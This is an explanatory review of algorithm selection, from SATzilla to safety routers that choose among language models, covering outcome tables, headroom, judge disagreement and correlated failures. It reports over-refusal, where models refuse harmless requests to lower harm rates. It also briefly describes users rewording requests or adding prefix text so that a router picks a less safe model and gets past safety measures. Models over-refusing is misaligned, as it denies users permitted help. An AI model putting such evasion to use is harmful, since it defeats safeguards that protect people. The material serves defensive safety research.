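# Choosing the safest AI model for each request: algorithm selection and black-box routing

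## Choosing one system per case: from problem solvers to language models

Algorithm selection means choosing which of several programs should handle each case of a problem. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly for planning, scheduling and logic, where several good programs exist and none is fastest on every case. The usual method is to run every program on many past cases, record how each one did, and train another program to predict which one will do best on a new case.

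Companies that offer AI services now face a choice of the same form. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write replies to users, and a service may have several, from different makers or of different sizes. Most programs that divide requests among models do so to save money, by sending easy requests to cheap models. But models also fail on different requests. One may give dangerous medical advice yet refuse to help with a burglary, while another may do the reverse. If such differences are regular enough to predict, a service could use the same kind of program to send each request to the model least likely to respond harmfully. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) report in *False Floors* that some commercial systems already classify requests and choose among models on safety grounds.

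An operator would want to know whether a learned program can make this choice well using only the request and the models' outward behaviour. The *pool* is the set of models the program can choose from, and the *router* is the program that assigns each request to one of them. The older literature calls these a "portfolio" and a "selector". An operator who can observe only outward behaviour has *black-box access*, which means they can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but cannot inspect its weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal activity while it runs. Anyone who rents a model from another company normally has only this kind of access.

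### Rice's formulation

John Rice gave the problem its standard form in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), a technical report that appeared in print a year later. He started from a space of problems, a space of algorithms and a measure of performance. Each pairing of a problem with an algorithm has a value on that measure, such as the seconds taken or the size of an error. The aim is to find a mapping, S(x), that takes any problem x to an algorithm that performs well on it.

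*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) defines the task using a measure m(A, i) of how poorly algorithm A performs on a particular case, or instance, i. A selector s chooses an algorithm s(i) for each instance, and the goal is to find the selector that minimizes the sum of m(s(i), i) over all instances.

Rice refined the model so that the selector works from *features*, measurable properties of the instance, because a list of past instances and the best algorithm for each would be useless on a new one. Kotthoff (2012), in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, notes that most practical systems use this refined version and that features often make the approach feasible. Rice called finding good features "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of the problem, and this is still true fifty years later.

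Rice drew on approximation theory, so he asked whether a best mapping exists and whether it is unique. Practitioners mostly skip both questions and settle for a mapping that improves on what they have. They prefer one that generalises to new problems over one that fits the old ones perfectly. Rice's highest aim was to choose the best algorithm for every problem, but he also listed more modest goals, such as choosing one algorithm for each class of problems or finding the best mapping within a limited family. Kotthoff observes that the modest goals are the common ones because there is seldom enough data for the ideal.

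The data come from a training phase, in which the designers run every algorithm on a sample of instances and fit a predictor to the results. Kotthoff writes that if the sample does not represent the instances that arrive later, there is little hope of finding even a good mapping from instances to algorithms. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch between training instances and later ones *distribution shift*.

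Selection also depends on the algorithms having different strengths, which *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) calls performance complementarity. The gains are large when different algorithms are best on different instances, and those that win on some instances do badly on others. If ten excellent algorithms all fail on the same cases, choosing among them can't prevent those failures. Even with a complementary set, selection helps only if some feature of the instance is quick to compute and indicates which algorithm to prefer.

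Complementarity appears in practically every hard problem that researchers have examined, but it depends on the particular algorithms and instances, so researchers have to measure it for each pool. Kerschke and colleagues think it is a mistake to explain complementarity, as people sometimes do, by the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. The theorem covers entirely arbitrary search problems, while the problems anyone wants to solve have compact descriptions and so are far from arbitrary.

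### Ten requests and three models

Suppose an operator has three language models, sends the same ten requests to each, and has a reviewer judge every response.

| Request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | safe | harmful |
| 2 | harmful | safe | safe |
| 3 | safe | harmful | safe |
| 4 | safe | harmful | safe |
| 5 | safe | harmful | safe |
| 6 | safe | safe | harmful |
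| 7 | safe | safe | harmful |
| 8 | safe | safe | safe |
| 9 | safe | safe | safe |
| 10 | safe | safe | safe |
| **Share harmful** | **20%** | **30%** | **30%** |

Such a record, with one row per request and one column per model, is an *outcome table*. An operator who had to use a single model for everything would choose A, the *best fixed model*, and accept harm on 20% of requests. The *oracle* is a hypothetical router with access to every entry in advance. It would send request 1 to B, request 2 to B or C and the rest to A, and would do no harm. The *headroom* is the difference between the two harm rates, here 20 percentage points. In work on problem solvers, the best fixed model is called the "single best solver", the oracle is called the "virtual best solver", and the headroom is the gap between them.

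All of the headroom comes from requests where A fails and some other model does not. In the table, these are requests 1 and 2. If B had also been harmful on request 1, every model would have failed on it, and the headroom would have been 10 points. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves in general that, when answers are scored as right or wrong, the oracle's advantage equals the probability that the best fixed model fails while at least one other succeeds.

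A is already safe on the other eight rows, so switching to B there cannot help and may cause harm. Sending request 3 to B, for example, replaces a safe response with a harmful one. A router that sent only request 1 to B would halve the rate of harmful responses, to 10%. If it also sent requests 3 and 4 to B, the rate would rise to 30%, which is worse than having no router.

The table favors A because it shows results an operator would not have when choosing a model. A has the lowest harm on these ten requests, but the operator must choose before they arrive. The *deployable baseline* is the best fixed model chosen using only training data, while the *hindsight baseline* is the best one chosen using the test answers. Nobody can use the hindsight baseline in practice.

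A real router has to predict the entries. The usual measure of such predictions is the *AUROC*, the chance that a predictor gives a random harmful case a higher risk score than a random safe one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Model A has two harmful requests and eight safe ones, which makes sixteen pairs. A predictor that scores the harmful request higher in twelve of them has an AUROC of 0.75. This measures how well the predictor orders requests for one model, but the router has to compare models on one request. A predictor might rank A's requests perfectly and still give them all risk scores that are too low, and the router would then stay with A when it should switch to another model. For this reason Bhatti and Vaddina warn that an operator can't judge from any single AUROC whether routing will be worthwhile.

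### SATzilla

The standard success story for algorithm selection comes from logic. The propositional satisfiability problem (SAT) asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. For example, "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)" is true when x and z are true and y is false. Each bracketed part is called a clause. Engineers translate planning, scheduling and verification tasks into such formulas and use programs called SAT solvers to solve them. A solver may take milliseconds on one formula and weeks on another of the same size.

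SATzilla is a selector for SAT solvers, built at the University of British Columbia. Xu, Hutter and colleagues describe how it was built in *SATzilla* (2011), an article that first appeared in a journal in 2008. For the 2007 version, they gathered 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions in three categories: random, handmade and industrial. They picked seven solvers, each of which had been the best on some group of formulas, and ran all seven with a limit of 1,200 seconds. About 68% of the formulas were solved by at least one solver. They discarded the rest, because a selector can't learn anything from a formula that no solver can solve. This gave them an outcome table with running times in place of verdicts.

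Next they computed 48 features for each formula. Most are simple counts, such as how many clauses and variables there are, how often each variable appears, and how evenly plain and negated variables are balanced. Fifteen come from *probes*, short tests in which SATzilla runs a search on the formula for about a second. It records how deep a tree search went before hitting a contradiction, or how quickly a local search, which flips one variable at a time, reduced the number of false clauses.

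From the features the team fitted a separate predictor of running time for each solver. They worked with the logarithm of the time, because times range over so many orders of magnitude, and used ridge regression, a simple linear method. The prediction for a formula is a weighted sum of its features and of products of pairs of features, with weights

w = (δI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy,

where Φ holds the feature values of all training formulas, y the logarithms of the measured times, I is the identity matrix, and δ is a small constant (0.001) that keeps the weights from growing too large. Runs that hit the time limit needed special treatment, since they reveal only that the true time was longer. The team filled in an expected time for each such run, refitted the predictor, and repeated this until the numbers settled. They also tried more elaborate kinds of regression and found no gain worth the extra computing.

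One reason to predict seven running times, rather than train a single classifier to name the fastest solver, is that a plain classifier counts every wrong answer the same. In selection, a wrong choice wastes almost no time if the chosen solver is nearly as fast as the best, but a great deal if it never finishes.

When a new formula arrives, SATzilla goes through these steps:

1. It runs a short fixed schedule, the same for every formula in the category. For random formulas this was five seconds of one solver, which disposed of 47.8% of them, and then two seconds of another, which solved 28.8% of what was left. The predictors therefore have to deal only with the harder formulas.
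2. It computes the features, with a limit of 60 seconds. If they are not ready by then, it gives up on prediction and runs a backup solver that the designers have chosen in advance. This happened on 15.5% of the industrial test formulas.
3. Otherwise it predicts the running time of every solver and starts the one with the lowest prediction.
4. If that solver crashes, it starts the next best.

*Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (2011) reports that a later version predicts how long the features will take to compute and goes straight to the backup if the estimate exceeds two minutes.

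The designers also searched for the best subset of solvers to keep, and found that dropping a solver can improve the system's overall performance. Because predictions are imperfect, the system may often choose a solver that is rarely the best over better ones. The same can happen in any pool, including one of language models.

In its first competition, in 2003, SATzilla came second in two categories and third in another. In 2007, against more than thirty solvers, it won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. In the team's own tests, SATzilla was on average more than three times as fast as the best of its component solvers on random formulas. It took about 45% less time on handmade formulas and was 23% faster on industrial ones, where computing the features alone took about 14 seconds. On a mixture of all three, average time fell from 389 seconds to 159.

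One version of SATzilla included a solver called Eureka, and the organisers ran that version outside the medal ranking. Eureka's source code was not public, but SATzilla needed only its running times. Selection of this kind therefore needs only black-box access to the solvers or language models. The team also rebuilt the system to predict a solver's competition score instead of its running time, and the new version did even better. Such a system can predict any measure that gives each case its own number, such as whether a language model's response was harmful.

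SATzilla went on to dominate the field so thoroughly that the organisers of the SAT competition barred selectors for some years to return attention to the solvers themselves. The SATzilla team had already stepped back by choice. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla Results from the Data Analysis Track of the 2011 SAT Competition*, explain that they did not want to discourage new work on solvers. A selector depends on the solvers in its pool and cannot solve a formula that defeats all of them.

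### The selection competitions of 2015 and 2017

One celebrated system in one field could be a lucky case. A broader test came from two competitions among selectors, which drew on a public library of outcome tables from many kinds of problem. Lindauer and colleagues, who report on both, graded each entry by the share of the headroom it left unused:

remaining gap = (selector's cost − oracle's cost) / (best fixed algorithm's cost − oracle's cost).

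A perfect selector scores 0, and one that only matches the best fixed algorithm scores 1. A score above 1 means the operator would have done better to use that fixed algorithm for every case. The best fixed algorithm is chosen on training instances, so an operator could actually deploy it. Researchers still use this measure, for example in *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026), a study of route-planning algorithms.

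In 2015 eight systems competed on thirteen outcome tables, twelve of which recorded the running times of at least four algorithms. The winner, zilla, closed 63% of the gap, and every entrant closed more than half. Two years later, on eleven tables, eight of them new, the winner closed 62%. Both results are substantial gains over using one algorithm for everything. There was no visible progress between the two competitions, though the tables in the second were harder. In 2015 the differences between entrants were not statistically significant, simple untuned selectors finished close behind the leaders, and quadrupling one system's training time barely helped it.

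Scores varied widely around the average. The bottom two entries in 2017 scored 2.10 and 2.51, so their users would have done far better with no selector. On some tables, nearly every entry did poorly. On one of them, the task was to pick the best machine-learning method for a given data set, and six of the eight entries did about the same as the best fixed method or worse. There was little room for improvement there, because the oracle beat the best fixed method by a factor of only 1.02.

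The other famous failure was on a set of random SAT formulas, where the oracle was twelve times as fast as the best single solver, so small headroom does not explain it. Most of the 2015 entrants did no better on these formulas than that single solver. The solvers that did well on them make random choices, and the organisers had data from only one run of each. When a solver's time on the same formula varies between runs, an oracle that picks the fastest recorded run is partly selecting for luck. Lindauer and colleagues cite later work showing that such noise inflates the oracle's measured performance, and they advise against using this data at all.

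Luck can also decide who wins. The 2017 winner had an unusually high score on one table. When the organisers reran it with 1,500 different random seeds, fewer than one run in two hundred did as well. With its median score on that table, it would have come third.

So a large gap between the best fixed algorithm and the oracle is a reason to try selection, but selection can still fail. Kerschke and colleagues report that the best selectors close between 25% and 96% of the gap across a range of combinatorial problems.

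### What changes with language models

Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, treat the routing of language models as Rice's problem but call the analogy "useful but incomplete", mainly because of how performance is scored. Running times are measured so finely that two solvers almost never tie, whereas language models' answers are often marked only right or wrong, and many models get the same questions right. In their tests of 66 models on four sets of questions, the share of models tied for the top score on a typical question ranged from 36% on one set to 88% on another. With so many ties, "the best model" for a request means little, and a router trained to pick a single winner is learning arbitrary labels.

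They also found that headroom is a poor guide to what a router will achieve. Two of their sets, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics, had almost the same headroom, about 0.19 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple router closed 8% of the gap on the mathematics set but did worse than the best fixed model on the science set. Shihab and colleagues got similar results with eight small models on four sets of questions, where the strongest router they tested recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the oracle's advantage. These gains are small compared with the roughly 60% of the gap that the winning selectors closed in 2015 and 2017. Both studies concern correct answers, and routing to avoid harm has its own difficulties.

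The most basic one is detection of failure. A SAT solver fails visibly, by crashing or running out of time, and anyone can check a satisfying assignment against the clauses. SATzilla's fallback to the next best solver depends on this, as does the simplest alternative to selection, running every solver in parallel and stopping when one finishes. A harmful response from a language model can look like any other response, so an operator who runs every model in the pool gets one reply from each, with nothing to mark the safe ones. A person or an automated judge has to assess them, and judges differ. Bhatti and Vaddina used published verdicts from two AI judges and counted a reply as harmful if either judge did.

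Refusal also complicates the measure. A solver that gives up gets no credit, but a model that refuses every request has a perfect record on harm. Refusing a harmless request is called *over-refusal*, and a router that only minimises harm will tend to choose the models that do it most. In one pool of 44 models, Bhatti and Vaddina found that the least harmful model refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

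Harm is also rare among good models, at least on some kinds of request. The safest model in that pool gave a harmful reply to 3.3% of a set of dangerous chat requests. On a set of tool-use tasks containing planted instructions meant to divert the model, the safest system failed about 0.2% of the time. At that rate, an operator would need nearly 5,000 test cases to see ten failures, which is very few to learn a pattern from. But on a collection of attacks aimed at stealing data, the safest system still failed in 26% of cases.

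Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get a good reply once and a bad one the next time. The solvers that caused so much trouble in 2015 also behaved partly at random. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) calculates how this randomness affects an oracle built from one reply per model. For one pair of models, the oracle's success rate ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending only on which of the recorded replies went into the table. That 2.8-point range is almost five times the estimated headroom the oracle was meant to measure, which was 0.58 points.

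Someone who submits a scheduling formula wants it solved and has no reason to mislead SATzilla, but someone who wants help with a crime would like a safety router to choose badly, and can reword the request until it does. In the toy table, a person who wants a harmful answer to request 3 only needs to make it resemble the requests that go to B. Bhatti and Vaddina cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which adding text before a query changed the router's decision and could get the query past safety measures. Such an attack requires no access to any model's weights. Hostile users also keep causing distribution shift, because they move on to new kinds of request when the old ones stop working. Bhatti and Vaddina say that a safety router exists for requests unlike the ones it was tuned on, so Kotthoff's warning about unrepresentative samples applies to it.

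Probing a language model also differs from probing a solver. SATzilla's one-second trials work because a solver runs the same way whether or not it is being timed, and because the trial is the same kind of work as the job itself. A probe of a language model is more text, and the model's output depends on all the text it receives. A question that resembles a safety test may get a cautious reply from a model that would have answered the user's real request without caution. Asking the model directly produces a *self-report*, a statement about its own safety, confidence or future behaviour, but it comes from the model whose reliability is in doubt. Wording alone can shift such signals. Bhatti and Vaddina found that an attacker who chose the phrasing of a planted instruction could make one model much less likely to mention it.

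## The outcome table: which model was safe on which request

A router can learn only what its outcome table records, so its choices depend on how the operator makes the table. The replies are usually scored by another language model following written instructions, because there are too many for people to read. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how randomly it picks its words, on 3,150 dangerous prompts across ten languages. They ran every prompt ten times and collected 1.9 million replies. Their judge, GPT-5.2, scored each reply from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal), and they counted 4 and 5 as safe.

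Every model has to answer every request, since a model that got only the easy ones would look safer than it is. This rule can exclude a lot of data. Bhatti and Vaddina used HELM Safety, a public collection of safety test results, and kept only the 393 dangerous requests that had verdicts for all 44 models. The same rule left them with 478 of the 7,735 scenarios in a collection of tests for AI agents.

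### What "safest" means

Whoever writes the judge's instructions decides what the router will look for. Suppose the ten requests in the earlier example were all dangerous, and the operator also tries the three models on an equal number of harmless requests, with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to dangerous requests | 20% | 30% | 30% |
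| Refusals of harmless requests | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Harmless requests left without a useful answer | 40% | 35% | 15% |

A is the safest model if only harm counts. If the operator treats a needless refusal as half as bad as a harmful reply and adds the two up, A scores 35, B 32.5 and C 35, so B has the lowest score and is the best choice. If the operator gives the same weight to every harmless request that didn't get a useful answer, whether the model refused or answered badly, the scores are 40, 47.5 and 37.5, and C is the best choice. In most services harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones, so the lower rows of the table matter even more.

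Real models show the same conflict. The least harmful of Bhatti and Vaddina's 44 models ranked only 37th on over-refusal. One remedy is to test each model on pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, scores models this way because a low harm rate is not enough if the model gets it by refusing harmless requests. For example, a question about killing a person might be paired with one about killing a frozen computer program.

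A reply can also be harmless because the model did not understand the question. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of dangerous prompts in African languages, therefore uses three labels: harmful, refused and "deflected", which covers misunderstandings and answers that miss the point. Switching from English to an African language did not consistently raise the share of harmful replies, but it sharply raised the share of deflected ones. An outcome table with only two labels would record deflected replies as safe, and a router trained on it could learn to send requests in a given language to the model that understands that language least. How much this matters depends on the models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked the Grok family, the only one in their pool that seemed likely to have this problem, and estimated that 2.2% of its replies came from not understanding the question.

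### When judges disagree

HELM Safety publishes verdicts from two automated judges, a GPT model and a Llama model. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the verdicts match on 82.8% of replies and rank the 44 models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.859 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order). But the two safety rankings put different models first, and only three models appear in both top fives. For over-refusal, the correlation is 0.498 and only one model appears in both top fives.

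The judges' disagreement matters more for a router than for a ranking, because a router learns from individual verdicts and the errors don't average out. A predictor that reproduced one judge's verdicts perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.746 against the other's. A router can learn either judge's verdicts, so Bhatti and Vaddina do not treat this figure as a ceiling. But an operator who trains a router with one judge and audits it with another can get a poor result even if the router predicts the first judge's verdicts perfectly. They therefore think that anyone reporting a safety comparison should name the judge.

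When the judges disagree about a reply, Bhatti and Vaddina's rule counts it as harmful if either judge labels it harmful. This is cautious, but it raises every model's harm rate and produces a target that matches neither judge. Dropping the disputed requests gives cleaner labels but removes borderline cases that an operator will still face in use.

Human reviewers can check the judges, though they disagree too. In the multilingual study, two people reviewed the same 300 replies, and their safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched GPT-5.2's 93% to 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 to 0.83. Agreement was lower on the harder material in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). Two of its authors labeled 1,200 replies from small models as refusals or not, and their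 kappa was only 0.65 before they discussed their differences.

Errors that affect one model more than another can change the ranking. Bhatti and Vaddina analyzed a set of attacks on AI agents in which one of the five models under test was also the judge. It judged attacks successful in 26% of its own episodes and 57.5% of the other models' episodes. It may be the safest of the five, or it may have judged itself leniently, and these data are not enough to tell which.

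### SCRouterBench

Many safety tests contain only dangerous requests. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, built a table called SCRouterBench that mixes them with ordinary ones. Of its 38,869 requests, 19,882 are ordinary tasks such as exam questions, mathematics and following instructions. The other 18,987 test what the team calls security, in nine dimensions:

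| Dimension | Requests | A reply scores well if it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,000 | contains little or no toxic language |
| Stereotypes | 1,994 | does not agree with the stereotype |
| Misleading examples | 1,996 | does not give the label the attacker wants |
| Privacy | 2,000 | does not leak the personal information |
| Ethics | 2,000 | correctly judges whether an act is wrong |
| Fairness | 1,997 | correctly predicts a person's income |
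| Harmful requests | 4,732 | is safe according to an automated judge |
| Cyber risk | 768 | is safe according to an automated judge |
| Jailbreaks and planted instructions | 1,500 | does not contain the attacker's target text |

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals. "Security" here covers more than avoiding harm, because a model loses points on ethics and fairness just for being wrong. A reply with no visible final answer scores zero on every dimension, even when the request is dangerous and giving no answer would do no harm.

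The team used twelve models with public weights, ranging from 0.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and ran each at twelve output-length settings. Eleven settings were length limits stated in the prompt, from 10 to 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the twelfth had no length instruction. Each request therefore has 144 scores, one for each combination of model and length setting. Including another 2,753 requests from nine other sources, which the team kept for testing, there are about six million labeled replies. The team checked the security labels against a second automated judge, with agreement (kappa) of at least 0.76, and dropped requests whose labels they could not settle. When dividing the data, they kept requests built from the same template together so that a router could not train on near-copies of its test questions.

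The models ranked very differently on usefulness and security. Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco trained for security work, came first in security but ninth in usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B came fourth in usefulness and ninth in security. Raising the limit on response length to about 4,000 tokens increased Qwen3-Coder-30B's usefulness score from 10.4% to 79.4%, but its security score was highest at 120 tokens, because a refusal takes few words. The team's own router, SCRouter, therefore predicts usefulness and security separately.

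They also measured how widely the oracle's choices are spread. If the oracle picks model m for a share p_m of requests, the entropy of its choices is

H = −Σ p_m log₂ p_m,

and 2^H is the number of equally popular models that would give the same spread. Across the dimensions H ranged from 2.5 to 3.4 bits, which is equivalent to 6 to 11 of the twelve models. The team concludes that no single model is best for most requests. But a wide spread is weak evidence of this when many models tie. Twelve identical models would tie on everything, and an oracle that broke the ties at random would reach the maximum, 3.58 bits.

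### Headroom and its size

The identity for headroom given earlier takes one line to derive. Let b be the best fixed model. The oracle does harm only when every model in the pool fails, so

headroom = P(b fails) − P(all fail) = P(b fails and at least one other model is safe).

The second step works because the requests on which all models fail are a subset of those on which b fails.

A larger pool doesn't always have more headroom. In Bhatti and Vaddina's HELM data, the better model in a random pair gave harmful replies to 21.6% of dangerous requests on average, and the pair's oracle did so for 15.7%, a headroom of 5.9 points. With five models, the rates were 10.6% and 2.9%, and headroom grew to 7.7 points. With all 44, the best fixed model's rate was 3.3% and the oracle's was 0%, so headroom fell to 3.3 points. Adding models gives the oracle more to choose from, but it also makes it more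 likely that one of them is very safe on its own.

These figures use the hindsight baseline. Bhatti and Vaddina also measured what an operator would face with new kinds of request. For pairs of models on seven benchmarks, they chose the deployable baseline using some categories of request, then compared it with the oracle on others. A headroom of 0.080 means that perfect choices would prevent eight harmful replies per hundred requests.

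| Benchmark | Models | Test items | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, HarmBench requests | 44 | 393 | 0.080 |
| HarmBench, with attacks | 19 | 2,210 | 0.062 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 87 | 5,694 | 0.043 |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 | 44 | 0.019 |
| HELM, simple safety tests | 44 | 99 | 0.011 |
| HELM, XSTest | 44 | 200 | 0.008 |
| XSTest, human verdicts | 5 | 200 | 0.002 |

The benchmarks compute their scores differently. For instance, AIR-Bench treats anything short of a refusal as at least partly harmful, and each SORRY-Bench item is an average over ten prompts. On the last three benchmarks, between 16% and 40% of the models gave no harmful reply at all, so a router has almost nothing to improve.

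Some of this headroom can be gained without routing. On HELM, an operator would gain 0.045 of the 0.080 by picking the better model of each pair for the new categories and sending it every request. On HarmBench, doing the same would gain only 0.002, which leaves HarmBench with the most room for improvement from choosing a model for each request.

### Headroom that comes from luck

Suppose an operator unknowingly buys the same model five times under different names, and each copy fails independently at random on 10% of requests. All five fail together with probability 0.1⁵, so the oracle's harm is one in 100,000 and the headroom is almost ten percentage points. No router could capture any of that headroom, because nothing about a request indicates which copy won't fail.

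Testing more requests would not expose the problem; it would only make the ten-point estimate more precise. Shihab and colleagues developed a confidence interval for headroom that stays valid even when the same data is used to pick the best fixed model. They compute separate intervals for the oracle's accuracy and for each model's, with a stricter error allowance for the models because there are several. The lower limit for headroom is then the oracle's lowest plausible accuracy minus the highest plausible accuracy of any model. For eight small models on school science questions, this widened the interval from 6.6–13.6 points to 1.6–18.1. The method protects only against the optimism that comes from picking the best model on the same data, so five identical models would still show headroom above zero, given enough requests.

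To detect luck, an operator has to run each model on the same request several times. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained one model five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 geometry problems. A version "covered" a problem if it answered correctly at least 10% of the time. The oracle covered 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best single version, which looks like substantial headroom.

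They then estimated how much of the headroom chance would produce. For each problem, they shuffled all 80 right and wrong marks, dealt them to five imaginary versions, and recalculated the headroom. It averaged 0.096 over 2,000 shuffles, so chance alone reproduced most of the original headroom, and the remainder was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). When they instead picked a version for each problem using eight of each version's answers, and scored the chosen version on its other eight, the headroom fell to 0.020.

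Versions that differ in overall quality need a different null model, and the team's second test allows for this. It assumes that version m's chance q of solving problem i depends only on how hard the problem is and how good the version is:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a_i + b_m.

This test found no significant headroom either (p = 0.063), but neither test is very sensitive. With 16 answers per version, each detected a true headroom of about 0.05 only half the time, and detecting it 90% of the time took 64 answers. When the researchers planted specialization that followed a visible feature of the problem, both tests detected it and a router recovered 0.079 of the 0.146 available. When they pooled larger and smaller models, the second test found real differences, but none of their routers gained anything.

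The additive model is a natural null model for safety as well. If each model has one level of caution and each request has one level of difficulty, the same model is best for every request and routing cannot help. The outcome table will still contain many rows where a weaker model did better by chance. Bhatti and Vaddina compared pools of two, three and five HELM models with a null of this kind, and in all six comparisons the real pools had no more headroom for routing than the null.

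Zhang, Patel and colleagues reached a similar view by factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits, or factors, that could explain a large table. On their main set of prompts, the leading factor was 7.4 times as strong as the next, so a model that refused one kind of dangerous request generally refused the others. On a second set the ratio was 3.3, just above their cutoff of 3. They had collected only one reply per prompt for that set, which can make a factor look weaker than it is. When they simulated a table with a single true factor, that factor accounted for 24% of the variation with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten.

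Language is a possible exception. The Grok models gave harmful replies most often in English (22.0%) and least often in Bengali (12.3%), while the GPT models' rates were often highest in Swahili or Javanese. A router can easily detect a request's language. But routing by language helps only if the models' safety ranking changes between languages, and a model's rate of harmful replies can vary widely without that model ever becoming the safest.

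The evidence of complementarity is better across types of attack. On HarmBench, the share of the variation in harm that belonged to particular pairings of model and attack was 0.185, against 0.065 expected from noise, and the model that was safest overall was not the safest against 14 of the 16 groups of attacks. On SORRY-Bench the share was 0.2025, but 84% of it was noise. Measuring this share is a better test than counting how often two models swap places, a popular argument for routing that Bhatti and Vaddina reject. If all models were equally vulnerable to each of 16 attacks, sampling noise alone would make 99.2% of pairs swap places at least once, and only 43.8% did in the real data.

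Outside safety the results are also mixed. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) collected ten answers from each of nine models to each of 5,000 questions and replaced single answers with majority verdicts. The oracle's accuracy stayed close to its original 82.7%, which was 14.3 points above the best router, so most of that headroom was not luck. In *VidRouteBench* (2026), which studies video generators, 47% of the apparent gap survived when the researchers chose the best system on one random run and scored it on another. The same analysis of twelve commercial language models found almost no predictable specialization. The study attributes the contrast to the video pool's mix of cheap and expensive settings, because it is easy to predict how well a cheap setting will work for a request. SCRouterBench has twelve length settings for each model, so some of its headroom may be easier to predict for the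 same reason.

### Models that fail together

Even the oracle has no safe model to choose when every model fails, so an operator wants models that fail on different requests. Models from different companies can still make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. This tendency is stronger among models that share a developer or an underlying design, and among more accurate models, so the best candidates for a pool may also make the most similar mistakes.

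Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly with 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17 (5.2%), so no router choosing among them could have gotten those right. Chen also estimated this share from the correlations between pairs of models, the usual way to judge a pool's diversity, and got 2.1%, about 40% of the measured share.

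Pairwise correlations between models' failures don't determine how often all the models fail on the same request. For example, two models might each fail on half of all requests, independently of each other. If a third model fails exactly when only one of them fails, the three never fail together. If it instead fails exactly when both fail or neither does, all three fail together on a quarter of requests. Every pair of models is uncorrelated in both cases, so an operator has to count the joint failures in the outcome table.

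Harmful replies cluster in the same way. On 90 of the 393 HELM requests, between 50% and 70% of the models gave a harmful reply, while on another 108 fewer than 15% did. Using only the other 43 models' results on a request, Bhatti and Vaddina could predict whether a model would fail on it with an AUROC of 0.80. Yet at least one of the 44 models avoided harm on every request. Unlike in mathematics, a model can always avoid this kind of failure by refusing. Adding one model that refuses everything brings the share of requests on which all models fail to zero, so a low share is reassuring only if the models also rarely refuse harmless requests.

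Chang and colleagues ran an unusually clean test of how different two models have to be before they refuse different requests. They took small models (one billion parameters) that had been pretrained, or first trained on general text, using 25 different collections of text, with three separate runs on each. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For every pair of models, they calculated how closely the rates of non-refusal matched from prompt to prompt, after correcting for the noise in 20 replies.

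| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the text nor the run | 0.779 |

In the top row, two versions of the same base model fail on nearly the same prompts, so adding the second to a pool gains almost nothing. A separate pretraining run adds some variety, and different training text adds little beyond that. The choice of text affected how often a model failed but had little effect on which prompts it failed on.

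Even the least related models tended to break on the same prompts. On the tenth of the prompts that most often broke one model, an unrelated model broke only about 8% less often. These models all had the same safety training, unlike commercial models, so a pool of commercial models may be more varied. Sharing a run had about the same effect when the team replaced the safety data with other public data.

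The remaining differences between runs persist across repeated replies, so they are not luck. A model's pattern of non-refusals on 50 random prompts identified its pretraining run among all 75 in 98% of trials. An operator can therefore measure these differences, but only by testing the actual models in the pool. When a provider replaces a model with a newly pretrained one, the old column of the outcome table is a poor guide to the new model, even if the data and safety training are the same. The most effective of 91 attack templates against one model was also the most effective against the newly pretrained model in only 27% of pairs.

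### Choosing a complementary pool

Testing every possible pool is impractical. There are more than a million ways to choose five models from 44. Shihab and colleagues suggest starting from one model, b, which the operator selects on separate data, and adding others for the failures they would cover. For a set S of added models, the coverage is

F(S) = P(b fails and at least one model in S succeeds).

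This is the headroom identity again, with b as the fixed model. The greedy procedure builds S one model at a time:

1. For each remaining candidate, count the requests on which b and every model added so far fail but the candidate succeeds.
2. Add the candidate with the highest count.
3. Repeat until the pool reaches the size the operator can afford.

In the earlier example, A fails on requests 1 and 2. B is safe on both, so the procedure adds B first. Adding C would then cover no additional requests.

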